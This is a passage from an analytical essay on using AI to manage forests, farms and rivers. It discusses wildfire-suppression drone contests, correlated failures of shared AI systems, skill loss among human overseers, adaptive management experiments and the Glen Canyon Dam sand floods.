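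- Anduril, a defence company, combined a watchtower and heat-sensing aircraft with drones that drop balls of fire retardant.
- Dryad Networks set out 170 solar-powered sensors that detect gases from smouldering wood before there are any flames. One drone then confirms the fire and another drops water on it.
- AURA Foresight mounted cameras on boom lifts and used ordinary commercial drones, an approach its co-leader compared to shopping at Home Depot.

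Nobody won the XPRIZE grand prize. Mouallem reported in *How to win an XPRIZE* that Anduril failed to detect either of its first two test fires and that three of the original five finalists withdrew. XPRIZE still awarded $4.55 million for progress, including $2.2 million to Anduril. AURA Foresight met the ten-minute limit for detection. Results from a separate satellite track showed that technical gaps still prevent reliable real-time detection from space.

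These results suggest that autonomous suppression will not transform fire management next year, but they are a poor guide to its effects in ten years. The contest now has a further phase of 12 to 15 months to turn the better systems into usable products. PG&E's *Meet the Future of Autonomous Wildfire Response* (2026), which announced the finalists, claimed that such technologies could work four times faster than current best practice.

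XPRIZE's stated aim is for people and "beneficial wildfires" to coexist safely. But according to Mouallem, the decoys in Alaska were a barbecue or a campfire, with volunteers standing nearby. The systems had to distinguish a dangerous fire from a cooking fire, but did not have to judge whether a wildfire would benefit the forest.

The need to act quickly makes it harder to judge which fires to let burn. XPRIZE's *Finals Testing Recap* (2026) explains that a drone can put out a fire in its first minutes but not an established one, so an agency that waits to see whether a fire stays mild loses its chance to use the drones. Unless officials decide in advance where and in what weather fires may burn, the drones will put out every fire they can reach.

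The same drones could also lead to more fire in the forest. An agency might let a remote fire burn if it trusted drones to stop any sparks that landed near a town. That would be a good way to achieve XPRIZE's stated goal, but the drones would need a rule to leave the remote fire alone, and the Forest Service's 2026 order instead requires suppressing every unplanned fire.

A smaller contest came closer to working with fire. Conservation X Labs' *Fire Grand Challenge Recognizes Top Teams Building the Next Wave of Wildfire* (2026) announced three winners, who shared $200,000. The grand prize went to an AI tool, developed with the Kalispel Tribe in Washington State, that helps communities plan how to reduce fire risk and restore land. One runner-up uses maps and local knowledge to burn land in Chiapas, Mexico, early in the dry season, which prevents more destructive fires later. Both projects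 deliberately restore or manage fire, but neither decides which wildfires to let burn.

Automated pest control, mostly on farms, is further along than autonomous firefighting. John Deere sells sprayers that use cameras to find weeds and spray only those spots. The company says farmers used them on about five million acres in 2025 and cut their use of some herbicides by nearly half. In Australia, conservationists use a device called the Felixer, which recognises feral cats by their shape and movement and squirts poison on their fur, while ignoring most native animals.

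These machines choose which species to kill, but they don't deliberately spare part of a pest population, as Arizona's cotton growers did with their refuges. Some farm systems do help farmers decide when not to spray. Traps with cameras count the moths they catch, and a farmer can hold off until the moths would cost more than spraying. This long-standing practice from integrated pest management protects some of the pests' natural enemies, but its purpose is to save money on this year's crop.

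### The same mistake in many places

Agencies now make different mistakes, so one region often does well in a year when another does badly. If all the agencies used the same AI system, a flaw in it could affect every region at once.

A shared system could be dangerous even if it were better than the separate systems it replaced. Suppose ten regions share a reserve of crews that can help up to three of them at a time. With separate systems, each region has a 10 percent chance of a serious failure each year, independently of the others. With a shared system, that chance falls to 5 percent, but all ten regions fail together. The average number of failures per year falls from 1 to 0.5, but the chance that failures exceed the reserve rises from 1.3 percent to 5 percent.

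A system can also fail because someone uses it in the wrong place. Galaz, Centeno and colleagues (2021), in *Machine intelligence, systemic risks, and sustainability*, call this "transfer context bias". They cite controversies in Indonesia over forest carbon models built for Australia. A model can also become unsuitable for the forest it was built for, if the climate changes and the old records no longer describe that forest. They add that failures can spread through connected systems even when people manage each part properly, and that attackers can exploit the connections. A large fire might also set off such failures if it burned the power and phone lines that the AI needed.

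Galaz and colleagues call many of these risks tentative and hard to quantify. Evidence from other fields suggests that the danger of shared errors is real:

- In 1970, about 85 percent of American maize had the same inherited feature, which saved seed companies from removing tassels by hand. It also made the plants vulnerable to a new strain of fungus, which destroyed around 15 percent of the national crop.
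- Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed mathematically in 2021 that firms can end up with worse employees if they all use the same algorithm to choose them, even if it is more accurate than the methods it replaces.
- In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. The more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

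The last result suggests that agencies could not protect themselves just by buying from different suppliers, although language models may not be representative of the systems that would manage forests.

Human managers are not independent either, which weakens the objection. The Forest Service kept its 10 a.m. policy for more than forty years, and foresters in many countries copied the German spruce plantations. An AI supplier could correct a flaw everywhere within days of finding it. Similarly, American seed companies quickly abandoned the vulnerable maize once they knew the cause.

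But a quick correction helps only if the damage can be repaired quickly. Farmers can plant different maize the next spring, but nobody can remove fifty years of fuel from ten regions in a season. Agencies could reduce this risk by using simpler rules in some forests and comparing the results. If the AI was better, those forests would be managed less well, and agencies would need to continue the comparison through years when it looked like a waste of money.

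### Success brings in people and money

An AI manager might do its job well and still increase the damage if people responded by building more houses. In the illustration, an agency with a 0.1 percent chance of an escape each year has a 97 percent chance of going thirty years without one. Few buyers would worry about fire after that record. The potential damage could keep rising long after the fuel had levelled off, because the number of houses has no such limit.

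Better fire protection could produce a levee effect in forests by encouraging people to live where fires are likely. Between 1990 and 2010, the number of American houses in or near wild vegetation rose by about 41 percent, from 30.8 million to 43.4 million. People move there for many reasons, so the increase alone does not show that fire protection attracts them. But the economists Patrick Baylis and Judson Boomhower found in 2023 that protection amounts to a large subsidy. In some risky and sparsely populated places, the expected future cost of fighting fires to protect a home exceeded 20 percent of the home's value. Cheaper and better protection would make the subsidy larger or less visible.

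Something similar could happen on farms. Galaz and colleagues report that automation seems to benefit large farms most, because they can spread the fixed costs over more land. They argue that this could encourage larger and simpler landscapes, with fewer kinds of crop and less wildlife. Such landscapes would be more vulnerable to drought or a new pest, even if every machine worked perfectly. This worry, which Galaz and colleagues trace to Holling and Meffe, is a prediction rather than a finding, and farms were becoming larger and simpler long before AI.

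Defenders of AI management can reply that people benefit greatly from living and farming where it used to be dangerous. If the chance of losing a house falls a hundredfold and the number of houses doubles, average losses are still fifty times lower. Governments can also limit building, as they have on some flood plains, and AI might help by giving insurers better estimates of the danger to each house. But a council would struggle to refuse new houses over a fire that almost nobody expects within thirty years.

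### Losing the people who could take over

Officials who are nervous about AI management often want a person to be able to overrule it. That person needs to recognise a dangerous situation and know what to do about it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation undermines this arrangement by handling the easy cases, on which operators used to practise, and leaving them the hardest ones.

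In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested how well 16 airline pilots had kept their skills by having them fly a simulator with much of the automation switched off. The pilots were a little rusty at handling the controls but still did it fairly well. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the plane's position and recognising that an instrument had failed. A duty officer in a fire agency would mostly need these mental skills.

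A 2025 study of Polish doctors found that skills may fade within months. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after clinics started using AI to help find growths. Doctors found growths in 28.4 percent of these colonoscopies before and 22.4 percent after. Other changes at the clinics might explain part of the fall, since the researchers did not assign doctors to use AI at random.

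Local knowledge may also be lost. Galaz and colleagues note that data-driven systems cannot easily capture the methods farmers develop over generations. If a family stops using a method for thirty years because a machine manages the land, there may be nobody left in the family who remembers how to use it.

Independent monitoring is at least as important as skill. If an AI manager measures fuel with its own sensors and then reports how well it controlled the fuel, a faulty sensor will make its decisions worse and its reports more favorable. An agency needs a second set of measurements, made by people who do not depend on the AI or its supplier. But after many years in which both sets agree, the agency will be tempted to cut that work. Outsiders may also struggle to see the supplier's data. Of the companies Galaz and colleagues examined that develop such technology for farming, forestry and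 fish farming, only 14 percent had publicly available data policies.

The usual remedy for lost skills is practice. Airlines send pilots to simulators, and an agency could run its forest without the AI for two weeks each year. Planned burning would be better, because it gives crews experience with real fire and reduces fuel. Losing some skills matters little if the machines are reliable enough and another machine can take over, such as an older, simpler system that the agency keeps ready.

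These answers are sensible, but they cost money every year and help only when something goes wrong, as a second factory would have for the screwworm barrier. An agency that adopts AI to save on staff is unlikely to spend the savings on keeping people in practice.

### Whether the instruction is to blame

An AI manager told to minimise this year's losses is obeying its owners when it puts out every fire. The forest may be worse off fifty years later, but nobody asked the AI to prevent that. On this view, the instruction is at fault, and a more capable AI would have done better with a better instruction.

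Holling and colleagues meant their optimiser to act as a "brain" for the full simulation, but they called that brain "a childish thing" that needed guidance. They thought only the people who make policy and the people who have to endure it could provide that guidance.

This reply is largely right about fuel, since an AI that planned far enough ahead and had a good model would set controlled burns. A capable AI could also warn its owners about a harmful order, for example by showing a fire chief how much fuel each year of full suppression would add and how large the eventual fire could be.

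Capability makes a bad instruction more harmful. A clumsy agency ordered to put out every fire misses some, and in mild weather these burn off a little of the fuel. A very capable AI would miss fewer, leaving more fuel to build up. Officials returned to full suppression in 2026 despite decades of warnings about fuel. A better warning from an AI might persuade them, but ignorance does not seem to have been the main obstacle.

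The people who pay for an AI manager may have good reasons to want the harmful instruction. PG&E, the Californian utility that co-sponsored the XPRIZE contest, can owe billions of dollars for fires that its power lines start, but it gains very little from a mild fire that reduces fuel in a distant forest. It therefore has good reason to want machines that put out every fire near its lines. Problems would start if an agency bought the same machines and used them with the same instruction everywhere.

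Rules for AI do not yet fill the gap. Galaz and colleagues searched 186 sets of principles for responsible AI and found far fewer mentions of climate, sustainability and the environment than of transparency, bias or accountability. They also noted that proposed regulations mostly aim to protect individuals, such as the buyer of an unsafe product, whereas a fuel build-up that might destroy a forest in 2070 has no identifiable victim today who could complain.

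Researchers could measure how much of the harm comes from the instruction by running the same AI manager twice in a simulated region, once told to minimise fire losses this year and once told to minimise them over a century. In both runs, housing, budgets and staff skills would change in response to the manager's success. The century-long goal should prevent most of the harm from fuel build-up. It would do less about the other problems, because towns would still grow where fires were rare, officers would still get little practice, and regions that shared a faulty model would still fail together.

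## Whether a manager can learn about conditions it prevents

An AI manager that plans a century ahead needs a model of how the forest behaves in conditions it may never have seen. If it puts out every fire within minutes, it collects excellent data on the forest without fire but none on how a mild fire would spread there. The better it controls the forest, the narrower the range of conditions in its records. Hopeful and worried views of AI management differ mostly on whether the AI can learn about the missing conditions in some other way. Without that knowledge, it may head into a crisis instead of changing course beforehand, even though its model has never made a wrong prediction.

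### Passive and active adaptive management

Adaptive management treats policies as experiments and revises them based on the results. Walters and Holling (1990), in *Large-Scale Management Experiments and Learning by Doing*, distinguished two forms of it from simple trial and error. A passive adaptive manager fits the single best model to existing records, acts as if it were correct, and refits it as data arrive. An active adaptive manager considers several possible models and chooses a policy partly to learn from it, weighing the yield lost now against the long-term value of knowing which model, if any, is right.

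They had two objections to the passive form. First, it tends to confuse the effects of management with those of the environment. Scientists with more than fifty years of records on some fisheries were still arguing about whether fishing or the environment had caused the declines. Second, when a manager acts on the wrong model, the right model may predict the same results from that action, so the results don't reveal the mistake.

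In 1985, for example, managers began releasing water into Everglades National Park in a more natural pattern, based on the single hypothesis that the animals needed it. Walters and Holling pointed out that white ibises might have moved north to the Carolinas because of changes there, or might have depended on shallow marshes at the edge of the Everglades, mostly outside the area the plan affected. If either was true, the birds would not recover, and the monitoring would not help explain why.

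An active manager would have set out the alternatives first. Walters and Holling gave an example in which an agency suspects that a larger fish stock would be more productive, but can find out only by cutting the catch for years. Keeping the present policy is worth 1 whichever view is right. The experiment is worth 0.5 if the present stock is already the best size, and 2 if a larger one is better. The experiment therefore has the higher expected value unless the agency is more than two-thirds sure that its present policy is right. A high discount rate reduces the value of 2, and experimenting may then never be the better choice.

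### A record that cannot settle the question

Suppose an agency holds a fish stock near 100,000 tonnes, where the fleet can take about 20,000 tonnes a year without shrinking it. Model A implies that this stock is the most productive size, and that a stock of 150,000 tonnes would yield only 15,000. Model B implies that the larger stock would yield 25,000. The two models agree at every stock size the agency allows. Bayes' rule gives the odds between them after each new measurement:

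$$\frac{P(B\mid\text{data})}{P(A\mid\text{data})}=\frac{P(B)}{P(A)}\times\frac{P(\text{data}\mid B)}{P(\text{data}\mid A)}$$

The agency starts with even odds. In the first year it measures a yield of 23,000 tonnes. That yield was equally probable under both models, so the last fraction is 1 and the odds stay even. They are still even after a hundred years of such results.

The agency then lets the stock grow to 150,000 tonnes and measures a yield of 24,000. If measurement errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5,000, this result is about five times as likely under model B, so the probability of model B rises to 83 percent. A second year with the same result raises it to 96 percent.

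Real models seldom make identical predictions, so a long record usually helps distinguish between them. With errors like these, the average evidence per year grows with the square of the gap between the two predictions.

| Gap between the predictions | Time to reach odds of 20 to 1, at the average rate |
|---|---|
| None | Never |
| 500 tonnes | About 600 years |
| 5,000 tonnes | About 6 years |
| 10,000 tonnes | About 18 months |

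This helps explain a result Walters and Holling reported from attempts to compute the best policy. The best choice in any year was usually either to ignore the uncertainty or to make a fairly dramatic change. Minor experiments reduce yield without providing much information.

An AI with better sensors could learn faster. Halving the scatter would cut the time needed from 600 years to 150, although some of the scatter comes from the fish and no sensor can remove it. When the gap is zero, neither better sensors nor cleverer analysis of the same records helps. Better control can even slow learning, because it prevents the accidental drifts to 125,000 tonnes from which a less precise agency sometimes learns.

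An AI could be an active adaptive manager, though. Walters and Holling analysed a case of ten similar lakes or fish populations, in which a new policy either halves a unit's yield or raises it by 20 percent, with no lasting effects. A manager who ignored the value of learning would try the policy only if the chance of failure was below two in seven. A manager who counted that value would try it on all ten units if the chance of failure was up to about 45 percent, and on fewer units as the chance rose further. A patient optimiser would therefore experiment more boldly than most agencies do, provided someone had included the right alternative among its models.

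### Losing the warning of a threshold

Growing fluctuations can warn that a threshold is near, but Carpenter and colleagues pointed out that a manager who suppresses fluctuations also suppresses this warning.

If half of each year's departure from normal carries over to the next, and random shocks with a variance of 1 arrive each year, the total variance is 1.33. If the carry-over rises to nine tenths as the threshold approaches, the variance rises to 5.3, which should be noticeable. But a manager who cancels the carry-over every year keeps the variance at 1 all the way to the threshold, so a neural network trained to detect growing fluctuations would find none.

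In this example, the signal moves to the manager's corrections, whose variance more than triples, from 0.25 to 0.81. A manager who cancels the carry-over so exactly must have noticed that it had grown. Similarly, in Ludwig and colleagues' model, spraying had to kill more and more budworm to keep the number of caterpillars constant. An AI that logs every intervention could watch for this, which gives it an advantage over an agency that reports only results.

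The remedy works only if the manager lets disturbances begin and then corrects them. When a drone puts out a fire in its first minutes, the forest has nothing to recover from, so nobody can measure how slowly it would recover. Putting out a small fire may also take no more effort after fifty years of fuel build-up than after five.

### The forecast trap

The fishing agency with even odds at least knows it is uncertain. Boettiger's *The Forecast Trap* describes managers who learn from data and become confident in the wrong policy.

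His first example is a simulated ecosystem in which bass and cormorants eat herring that nobody counts. The manager wants good catches of bass and herring, and plenty of cormorants. One model forecasts the numbers of bass and cormorants accurately, and the other gets both badly wrong. Yet the best policy according to the accurate model achieves only 38 percent of the possible benefit, while the best according to the inaccurate model achieves nearly all of it.

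A simpler simulated fishery shows how this can happen. The best policy is roughly to keep the stock at the size where it grows fastest. Model 1 is right about that size but badly wrong about the growth rates. Model 2 gets most of the growth rates nearly right but underestimates the stock size at which growth is fastest, so a manager who relies on it overfishes.

Boettiger started a simulated manager with 99 percent confidence in model 1 and let it update its beliefs. After one round of data, it had switched almost entirely to model 2, which forecast better. Learning reduced the value of the fishery by 58 percent, or by 32 percent when the manager had 42 models to choose from. The manager sees no evidence of the mistake, because the stock and the catch stay as low as model 2 predicts.

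The manager could have avoided the trap if the true model had been on its list. An AI can compare far more models than people can, which should help in simple fisheries. But Boettiger expected the trap to be more common in complex, partly observed ecosystems, because many models can fit the same data. His examples show that the trap is possible, but he did not claim to know how often it occurs.

He suggested that one way out is to try a policy that isn't optimal under any of the models, such as a smaller quota. The stock then grows to a size where model 2's errors become obvious. He added that such probing is not always a good idea.

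### Learning from simulations, other places and the past

An AI can practise on simulated collapses that nobody would risk in a real forest. But the programmer has to decide what happens in the simulation outside the managed range, which the records don't show. In the fishery example, the programmer would have to choose between model A and model B, or train the AI on both. The second option could produce a policy that does tolerably well under either model, and Boettiger saw promise in this approach. The AI learns to be cautious but doesn't learn which model is right, and the training offers little protection if both are wrong.

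Even when a simulation is accurate, an AI that learns to avoid a condition stops gaining experience of it. This is probably why the network in the one-species fishery still made the mistake of fishing heavily at very low stocks.

Neural networks can also fail badly outside the conditions they learned from. In 2025, Sanika Baste and colleagues took a network trained to predict river flow from records of Swiss catchments and tested it on increasingly heavy artificial storms. It could not predict flows above a certain ceiling, which was lower than the largest flows in its own training data. They tested one type of network, and river flow is simpler than an ecosystem with thresholds, but a flood manager would most need the predictions during such extreme storms.

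Data from other regions help if those regions follow different policies. If they all put out every fire, their combined records have the same gap as each one alone. Even when there is a good comparison, defenders of a policy can explain away its failure. Canada began a $300 million salmon programme in 1974, and its hatchery fish survived well at sea at first, but their survival later dropped sharply. Defenders blamed a warmer ocean. Critics replied that wild salmon in the same ocean had not declined consistently, and the defenders answered that hatchery fish might be more sensitive to warmth.

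Walters and Holling thought the only way to test that answer was to open more hatcheries in later years and see whether each went through the same decline. They called this a staircase design. It would have taken at least 25 years, although a few hatcheries that had opened later seemed to be following the same course.

Tree rings and lake mud are probably the best substitute for an experiment, because they record what happened before anyone imposed control. The fire scars in the Jemez Mountains, for example, rule out any model in which frequent fire destroys the old pines. But the scars record fires in forests that had last burned only a few years earlier. They can't show how a fire would behave today in a forest that has gone a century without one, which a manager needs to know before bringing fire back.

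### What small trials miss

A manager could also relax control in one small place, which is much safer than experimenting on a whole region, especially if the experiment might cross a threshold. An agency that wants to know how much phosphorus turns a lake turbid could risk one small lake out of fifty, but testing its only large lake would be reckless.

Small trials miss effects that occur only on a large scale. Walters and Holling noted that a local increase in a fish population can't show whether a larger population would colonise habitats at the edge of its range. Burning a single stand reveals little about how fire would cross a landscape. Budworm moths can also fly into an unsprayed plot from the sprayed forest around it.

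They suspected that managers would usually learn more from large experiments with crude measurements than from the small, precise ones that ecologists prefer. They wanted cheap methods such as satellite image analysis, even if less exact. AI is good at this kind of analysis, so it could make large experiments much cheaper to monitor. It would do less to reduce the yield that people give up while the experiment runs.

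### Why large experiments are rare

Lee (1999), in *Appraising Adaptive Management*, concluded that adaptive management had been more influential as an idea than as a way of learning about ecosystems. He drew partly on his own experience of trying to use it as a decision-maker. Walters (1997), in *Challenges in adaptive management of riparian and coastal ecosystems*, was similarly discouraged. Many of the planning efforts he reviewed had produced neither a useful model for comparing policies nor a good plan for an experiment.

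Lee gave several reasons. Most natural indicators yield one data point a year, so even a simple trend takes years to detect. Organisations reward managers for pursuing their objectives steadily and seldom reward them for discovering that they were wrong. An experiment can also reveal information that the manager's opponents will use. Most importantly, experiments change how people earn their living, and people who fear what an experiment will show can usually interfere enough to prevent a reliable result.

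The best example Lee could find was a declining fishery off northwest Australia. Keith Sainsbury, a government scientist, calculated that one set of experiments could quadruple the expected value of the catch. The experiments strongly supported one of four hypotheses, and officials changed the fishing rules after about a decade. Lee thought this worked partly because the value of the catch was a sensible measure of success. People often disagree about what they want from an ecosystem, and then this kind of calculation can't determine which experiment is worth running.

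An AI could help with the calculations, but its owners would still have careers to protect and would face fishermen who had lost income. Lee advised getting the opposing sides to agree on the questions before any experiment begins, which requires negotiation.

### The Grand Canyon floods

The Colorado River below Glen Canyon Dam is the site of one of the longest-running tests of adaptive management. The dam began holding back the river in 1963, which ended the large spring floods and trapped the sand they used to carry. *Evaluation of LTEMP sand management* (Topping, Grams and colleagues, 2026) puts the current sand supply at less than 5 percent of its pre-dam level. The river has been wearing away the sandbars that provide beaches, campsites and sheltered water for fish. A presentation published by the Bureau of Reclamation (2026), which runs the dam, estimates that more than 28 million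 metric tons of sand have eroded since 1963, mostly during a few periods of high releases.

Since 1996, managers have occasionally released artificial floods to rebuild the sandbars. Each lasts one to seven days, with water flowing at or above the maximum rate the power plant can use. The floods work best after a tributary such as the Paria River has washed new sand into the canyon, so later rules set an amount of sand that would trigger a release.

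Melis, Walters and Korman (2015), in *Surprise and Opportunity for Learning in Grand Canyon*, concluded that none of the programme's field experiments, on sand or on fish, had yet produced an unambiguous prescription. Only about half of the predictions in the original 1995 environmental study had proved correct. They thought models like these fail because people use them to predict outcomes in conditions with no historical data. The models still helped to show where knowledge was missing and rule out poor options, and the scientists learned a good deal from the surprises.

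One of the lessons concerned the humpback chub, a threatened native fish. Melis and colleagues compared how it did in cooler and warmer water, and with fewer or more trout, which prey on it:

| River temperature | Fewer trout | More trout |
|---|---|---|
| Cooler | Worse (1991–1993) | Worse (1994–1999) |
| Warmer | Better (2003–2009) | Not yet observed |

The river warmed because the reservoir was low, so nobody had planned the most informative part of the comparison. The table has no data for a warm river full of trout, just as the fishery example has none for a stock of 150,000 tonnes. The other cells can't show whether the chub would still do well under those conditions.

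The artificial floods have given clearer results, though Topping and colleagues describe some of theirs as preliminary. Sandbars grew at about 60 percent of the monitored sites during releases and had net erosion at only about 10 percent. Managers released floods for four of the five triggers from 2012 to 2016, and the sand gained during floods generally exceeded the sand lost between them. Erosion generally exceeded the gains from 2017 to 2025, when managers released floods for only two of five triggers. The two periods may have differed in other ways, so the frequency of floods might not explain the whole change. Topping and colleagues complained that managers had hampered learning by not following the experimental design.

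The bureau has made no release since April 2023. Walton (2026) reported in *At Glen Canyon Dam, Trump administration privileges hydropower over ecosystems* that enough sand had built up for one, but that the bureau cited the need for hydropower. In August 2026 the bureau also cancelled cold-water releases that had stopped smallmouth bass, an invasive predator, from breeding in the previous two summers. According to the Arizona Daily Star's *Feds nix Grand Canyon fish protection flows*, the cold-water releases had cost more than $20 million in replacement electricity, and a third year could have cost $40 million. The bureau had serious reasons, because the reservoir was less than a quarter full and close to the level at which the turbines would have to stop.

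Officials are relying on simulation to compare rules for running the dam from 2027. The U.S. Geological Survey's *Modeled sand transport, sandbar volumes, and reservoir operations for the Colorado River* (2026) predicts how each proposal would affect the sandbars and how often it would allow a flood. Simulation is reasonable here because scientists have measured sand through many real floods. Predictions about fish deserve less trust, particularly now that the river has bass as well as trout.

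An AI manager would not have removed the main obstacle in the canyon, which was that the bureau wanted to keep the water for power. Scientists already knew when to release a flood and had the instruments to measure its effects. An AI told to protect power generation would probably have refused to release it too. To get the experiment done, officials would have had to commit in advance to a certain number of floods per decade and say how low the reservoir had to be before they could skip one.

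Unplanned events can expose a manager to some of the conditions it normally prevents. In October 2026, heavy rain raised the river to at least 21,000 cubic feet per second, its highest flow since the last artificial flood, according to KJZZ's *Heavy rain boosts Colorado River in Grand Canyon to highest water level* (2026). An AI that monitored the canyon continuously could learn from such an event without anyone having to approve an artificial flood. But a widely watched gauge indicated more than double the real flow, because debris from an earlier flash flood had dammed part of the river beside it. An AI that trusted that gauge would have drawn the wrong conclusions from one of the few unusual events it could observe.
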